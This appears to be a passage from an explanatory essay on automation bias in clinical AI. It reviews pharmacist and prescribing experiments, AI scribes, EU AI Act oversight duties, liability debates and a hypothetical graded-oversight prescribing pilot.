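Tsai and colleagues (2025) studied an almost effortless check in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a trial with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image while webcams tracked where they looked, which the handbook log could not do. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. Half saw only the AI's judgement of whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of its certainty. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98% to 79% so that there would be enough mistakes to study.

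The pharmacists kept checking the photograph of the pills when they had AI help, and their gaze rested on it a median of four times per bottle with or without AI. They viewed it for a median of 0.80 seconds without AI, 0.80 seconds with the basic AI and 0.92 seconds with the histogram. They looked for longer when the AI was wrong (1.30 seconds, against 0.81 when it was right). This may mean that they noticed the conflict and looked again. But the researchers took many of the wrong predictions from images the model had failed to identify correctly, and those pills may have been harder for the pharmacists to identify too.

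The contrast with the students fits the idea that people skip checks that take effort. The pharmacists had the evidence next to the AI's answer and needed less than a second to inspect it, whereas the students had to open a page and read it. The participants and tasks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The pharmacists kept looking at the images, but this did not fully protect them from bad advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions from the same trial. Pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a correct bottle, they accepted it 81.2% of the time with the basic AI and 86.2% with the histogram. The unaided trials used different images, which may account for some of the gap.

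The results are much less certain for the more dangerous mistake, when the AI approved the wrong drug. Pharmacists caught this mistake 76.7% of the time with the basic AI and 83.3% with the histogram, compared with 81.2% of wrong drugs when they worked alone. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty safeguards against such errors. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, or 30 per group, so the difference between the two versions of the AI amounts to two decisions.

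## What Coiera infers for human oversight of clinical AI

Human oversight means that a person reviews an AI system's output and can reject or correct it. Hospitals and regulators often rely on it to keep clinical AI safe, but the students' behaviour in the prescribing experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will. Coiera and his co-authors drew several recommendations from the experiment about how clinicians should use decision support and how companies should design it, but the experiment did not test them.

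### A second check

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues argue that clinicians should make every effort to find errors themselves and treat decision support as an independent check. They warn that the software can replace the clinician's own search for errors.

Suppose software misses 10 in every 100 dangerous prescriptions and a doctor working alone misses 50. If the two check independently and the doctor heeds every correct alert, only 5 in 100 get past both. If the doctor relies on the software to find the errors, all 10 get through. The students were closer to the second case. They missed unflagged errors at a rate that would have let about 8 of those 10 reach the patient.

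Coiera gave a real example in *The ergonomics of AI* (2023), a podcast episode from the Royal Australasian College of Physicians. A patient died after a clinician prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs. The clinician had assumed the system was checking the prescription, but someone had turned the checker off.

Lyell and colleagues call verifying all prescriptions "impractical and undesirable". They advise clinicians to check whenever they suspect a safety problem, even without an alert, and when a medicine or condition is unfamiliar. Suspicion is a poor trigger because a missing alert may stop a doctor from becoming suspicious. Unfamiliarity is more useful, since doctors know whether they have prescribed a drug before, whatever the software shows.

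In the podcast, Coiera also recommends a design called critiquing, in which the clinician enters a plan and the software comments only if it detects a problem. He contrasts this with the "Oracle model", in which the software supplies an answer. Critiquing makes the clinician think first, which should help with diagnosis. But drug alerts already work this way, and a doctor can take the absence of an alert as a sign that the plan is sound. The students still missed most of the errors that the software didn't flag.

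### Training, warnings and prompts

Lyell, Coiera and colleagues report that attempts to counter automation bias, including exposing people to automation failures, training them about the bias and prompting them to verify, have had little success. In their 2019 paper, they call the bias "stubbornly resistant". They end with a short quiz for clinicians in which adding messages that prompt users to verify is one of the wrong answers. The right answer is to verify alerts, or their absence, against a trusted drug reference, but they acknowledge that researchers know little about what makes clinicians do so.

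The evidence is less bleak than this wording suggests. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review (abstract reproduced in Ethical Psychology, 2026) lists training and emphasizing user accountability among the things that reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), which the prescribing paper cites among its evidence for "little success", found lower rates of the bias when the researchers held people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Coiera said in the 2023 podcast that training "seems to make some impact".

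In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given flawed advice scored lower despite their 20-hour AI course. Training may reduce automation bias, but a hospital can't assume that trained staff will catch an AI's errors.

Lyell and colleagues therefore want designers to make checking easier. The software should show only the relevant information, when the clinician needs it, and add little work when the advice is correct. For the ibuprofen order, it might show the drug reference's line about warfarin beside the patient's most recent clinic letter.

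Showing doctors the evidence they need to check the software is easier for false alerts than for missing ones. The designer can put the evidence in an alert, but when the software has missed a problem, it can't select the relevant evidence. Showing each drug's main risks with every order would cover some of these cases, but doctors would probably soon stop reading them, as they do with excessive alerts.

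Designers can also change how easy it is to accept advice. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Heudel and colleagues report that automation bias is especially strong where an interface encourages people to accept the output by default, without justifying or verifying it. In the simulated prescribing system, for example, students had to give a reason to override an alert but could obey it by simply removing the medicine. Asking for a reason in both cases would be fairer, but it would slow down everyone who was right to obey.

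### Would more accurate software make things worse?

Lyell, Coiera and colleagues accept that more accurate software may reduce the overall error rate, but warn that high accuracy increases automation bias and leaves clinicians less able to detect the remaining failures. They cite Bailey and Scerbo's study, which tested monitoring rather than prescribing.

The warning is about the share of the software's failures that clinicians catch. Patients also care about the total number of errors, which can fall even as that share falls. The experiment's results allow a rough test, which is not in the papers:

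| | Software misses 10% of dangerous prescriptions | Software misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of correct alerts that students override** | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| **Share of the software's misses that students also miss** | 77.8% | 100% (worst case) |
| **Dangerous prescriptions that get through** | 15.3% | 10.1% |

Fewer dangerous prescriptions would get through with the better software, even if students trusted it completely and caught none of its failures. On these figures, reducing the software's failures by about a quarter is enough to guarantee an improvement. Accuracy is therefore worth pursuing, and automation bias cancels only part of the gain.

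Automation bias still matters to anyone who relies on the reviewer as a safeguard. If software fails in 10 of 1,000 cases and a hospital expects its doctors to catch half, it expects to miss 5 errors. If they catch only a fifth, it will miss 8. The remaining failures may also be worse than average, for example because they involve rare drug combinations that few doctors would recognise.

Evidence that accuracy makes people careless is easy to overstate. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot of AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. In the pilot, 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors, and clinicians signed nearly 15% without any edits. The second figure doesn't show how many notes went unread, because a clinician who carefully reads a correct note has no reason to edit it. The article nonetheless treats it as a sign of the temptation to stop checking.

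### From doing the task to supervising it

Drug alerts usually follow a decision that the doctor has already made. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, can take over more of the work. Lyell told The Medical Republic, in *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*, that clinicians who use such tools are "now supervising a machine that's performing the task". He also warned that clinicians who ignore good advice lose its benefit.

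How much supervision is possible depends on the device. Lyell, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues analysed medical devices that use machine learning and have approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* summarises the three levels of autonomy that they propose:

| Level | Example | The clinician's part |
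|---|---|---|
| **Assistive** | Software marks possible cancers on a mammogram. | Reads the same image and decides whether to agree with the marks. |
| **Autonomous information** | An electrocardiogram device measures and interprets the heart's rhythm. | Relies on the information to decide on a diagnosis or treatment. |
| **Autonomous decision** | IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. | Refers patients with positive results without having to interpret the photographs. |

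The levels also show where clinicians can realistically verify a result. A radiologist can check a marked mammogram by looking at it. A general practitioner who can't read retinal photographs cannot check IDx-DR, so following a wrong result would not count as automation bias under the 2017 review's criteria. A specialist will later examine patients the device wrongly refers, but patients it wrongly clears may not see anyone until their sight deteriorates, so those errors have to be detected some other way.

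Doctors remain responsible for their diagnoses and prescriptions regardless of what the AI contributed. Macquarie University compares this with self-driving cars, which need a driver always ready to take over. When the car's AI fails, the driver nearly always gets the blame.

### Watching AI in use

Regulators traditionally assess a medical device before it goes on sale. In *AI as an ecosystem* (NEJM AI, 2024), Coiera and his Macquarie colleague David Fraile-Navarro argued that this is not enough for generative AI, because the same input can lead to different outputs and the technology's inner workings are hard to inspect. They want evaluation to put less emphasis on pre-market assessment and more on surveillance in real use. They also propose treating the technology as an ecosystem, which means asking how well the whole system works when conditions or tasks change.

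AI scribes are a good example of the problem. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) write that clinicians have adopted them well ahead of robust evidence that they are safe. Many scribes fall outside the definition of a medical device, and their makers may update the underlying language models at any time. The two authors suggest mandatory incident reporting, surveillance after release and repeated evaluation as the models change. They don't claim that current scribes are demonstrably unsafe, and they note that scribes may help reduce burnout and overload, which also cause errors.

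Their editorial raises a concern closely related to automation bias, though it doesn't mention automation bias itself. Writing a note makes a clinician decide what matters and test ideas about the patient, and a clinician who only reviews a draft may skip some of that thinking. They cite a project in which AI drafted assessments of patients before anaesthesia. Experts rated most drafts positively but judged that about one in six had a negative effect on clinical decisions.

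Coiera's own experiments imply a weakness in surveillance, because incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. A clinician who overlooks an invented symptom in a note will not report it, so a low number of reports may mean the scribe is accurate or its users have stopped checking. Hospitals could tell which by having someone compare a random sample of notes with the recordings.

In November 2025, Coiera told a conference in Brisbane that makers of AI scribes should publish their performance data because "nobody reports the error rates", according to The Medical Republic's *Show us your work, AI scribe vendors told*. He added that many places had no clinical governance of AI.

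Coiera still wants health care to adopt AI quickly. In their national roadmap, *Don't Walk. Run. AI in healthcare*, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026) call for the energetic adoption of AI in Australia, with immediate funding for surveillance and independent reviews of how hospitals govern their systems. The following month, Coiera (2026) warned in *Don't walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare* that automation bias will sometimes lead clinicians to agree with unsafe recommendations. He also fears that over-reliance will erode their skills in diagnosis and treatment, and he is especially concerned about students and trainees who have yet to develop those skills.

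The roadmap proposes making AI competency a standard part of clinical education. This may be worthwhile for other reasons, but the joint papers give little reason to expect it to solve automation bias. Surveillance and hospital governance fit the papers' findings better, because neither depends on every clinician staying alert.

### Is a clinician in the loop enough?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that most clinical AI tools are likely to count as high-risk. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Dennstädt and colleagues, these duties become enforceable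 in August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

Awareness is a modest requirement. The students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and most still followed the false ones.

In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. They argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist sees a harmless thyroid cyst on an ultrasound scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who rejects it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the software turns out to be right. A doctor could therefore follow the AI without trusting it, and better verification would not change that.

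In a comment in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for effective oversight. As summarised in Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, these are knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

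The prescribing experiment suggests that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The students had no time limit, could override any alert and could leave out any medicine. Only their knowledge was clearly incomplete, because the researchers had not told them which types of error the software looked for. They still relied too much on the software. Busy clinicians often lack time as well, so their oversight could be weaker than the students', although their experience would help.

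Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. In extracts quoted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, they argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval. They also want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

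The case for shifting liability to the hospital is strong when it chooses the software and decides how many patients each doctor sees, because it can then do more than the doctor to prevent errors. But if personal accountability makes people check more carefully, as Skitka and colleagues found, removing all of it could make automation bias worse. Shared liability would avoid this by holding doctors responsible for ignoring obvious errors and organisations responsible for creating conditions in which nobody could find subtle ones.

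There are good reasons to keep clinician review despite its failures. Clinicians can know things missing from the record, such as that a patient stopped warfarin last year. They can also catch mistakes in text that reads well, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) insists on human review even for routine drafting because "a fluent paragraph can still be wrong". Imperfect review also prevents some harm. The students caught 22% of the errors that the software failed to flag, and prescribed the safe medicine in 36% of scenarios with a false alert. In the Kenyan clinics, 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations did not reach the final notes.

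Reviewers also introduce errors. If the prescribing software had blocked every medicine it flagged, with no override, it would have stopped all the dangerous prescriptions it recognised but none of those it missed. The students let through 8.3% of the ones it recognised. On these figures, which don't cover experienced doctors, the software alone would have let through fewer dangerous prescriptions than the students did with its help, unless it missed the danger in more than about 27% of scenarios. It would also have blocked every safe medicine it wrongly flagged.

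The value of human review depends on the accuracy of the system, the skill of the reviewer and the harm that each kind of mistake can do. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (2025) suggests making oversight proportionate to the potential harm, since reviewing every output is neither practical nor necessary.

### A hypothetical prescribing pilot

In a hypothetical pilot of this graded approach, a regulator lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

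Coiera's papers do not discuss a scheme like this, so applying their findings to it is an extrapolation. After the 100th patient, the AI moves to what the Macquarie group calls autonomous decisions. The early reviews are meant to protect the first 100 patients and to show whether the AI is safe enough for less supervision. Automation bias undermines both aims, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a mistake and count it as a success.

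If reviewers who catch every serious error found none in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. If they caught only half of the errors, it could be as high as about 6%. If they found none in 500 patients, these limits would be about 0.6% and 1.2%. The weekly samples would be slow to reveal a problem, because if 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a sample of 20 would include a wrong one only about one week in five.

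The pilot could measure how good its reviewers are. In some cases, physicians could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, so their judgement would be independent. The organisers could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue, without sending them to patients, and count how many the physicians caught. Lyell and Coiera's team did essentially this with the students.

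Neither method would reveal what the AI failed to ask. For example, some topical acne drugs are unsuitable during pregnancy. If the AI never asked about pregnancy and the patient didn't mention it, a physician reading the record could carefully check the prescription and wrongly approve it. Someone would have to contact a sample of the patients to find such errors.
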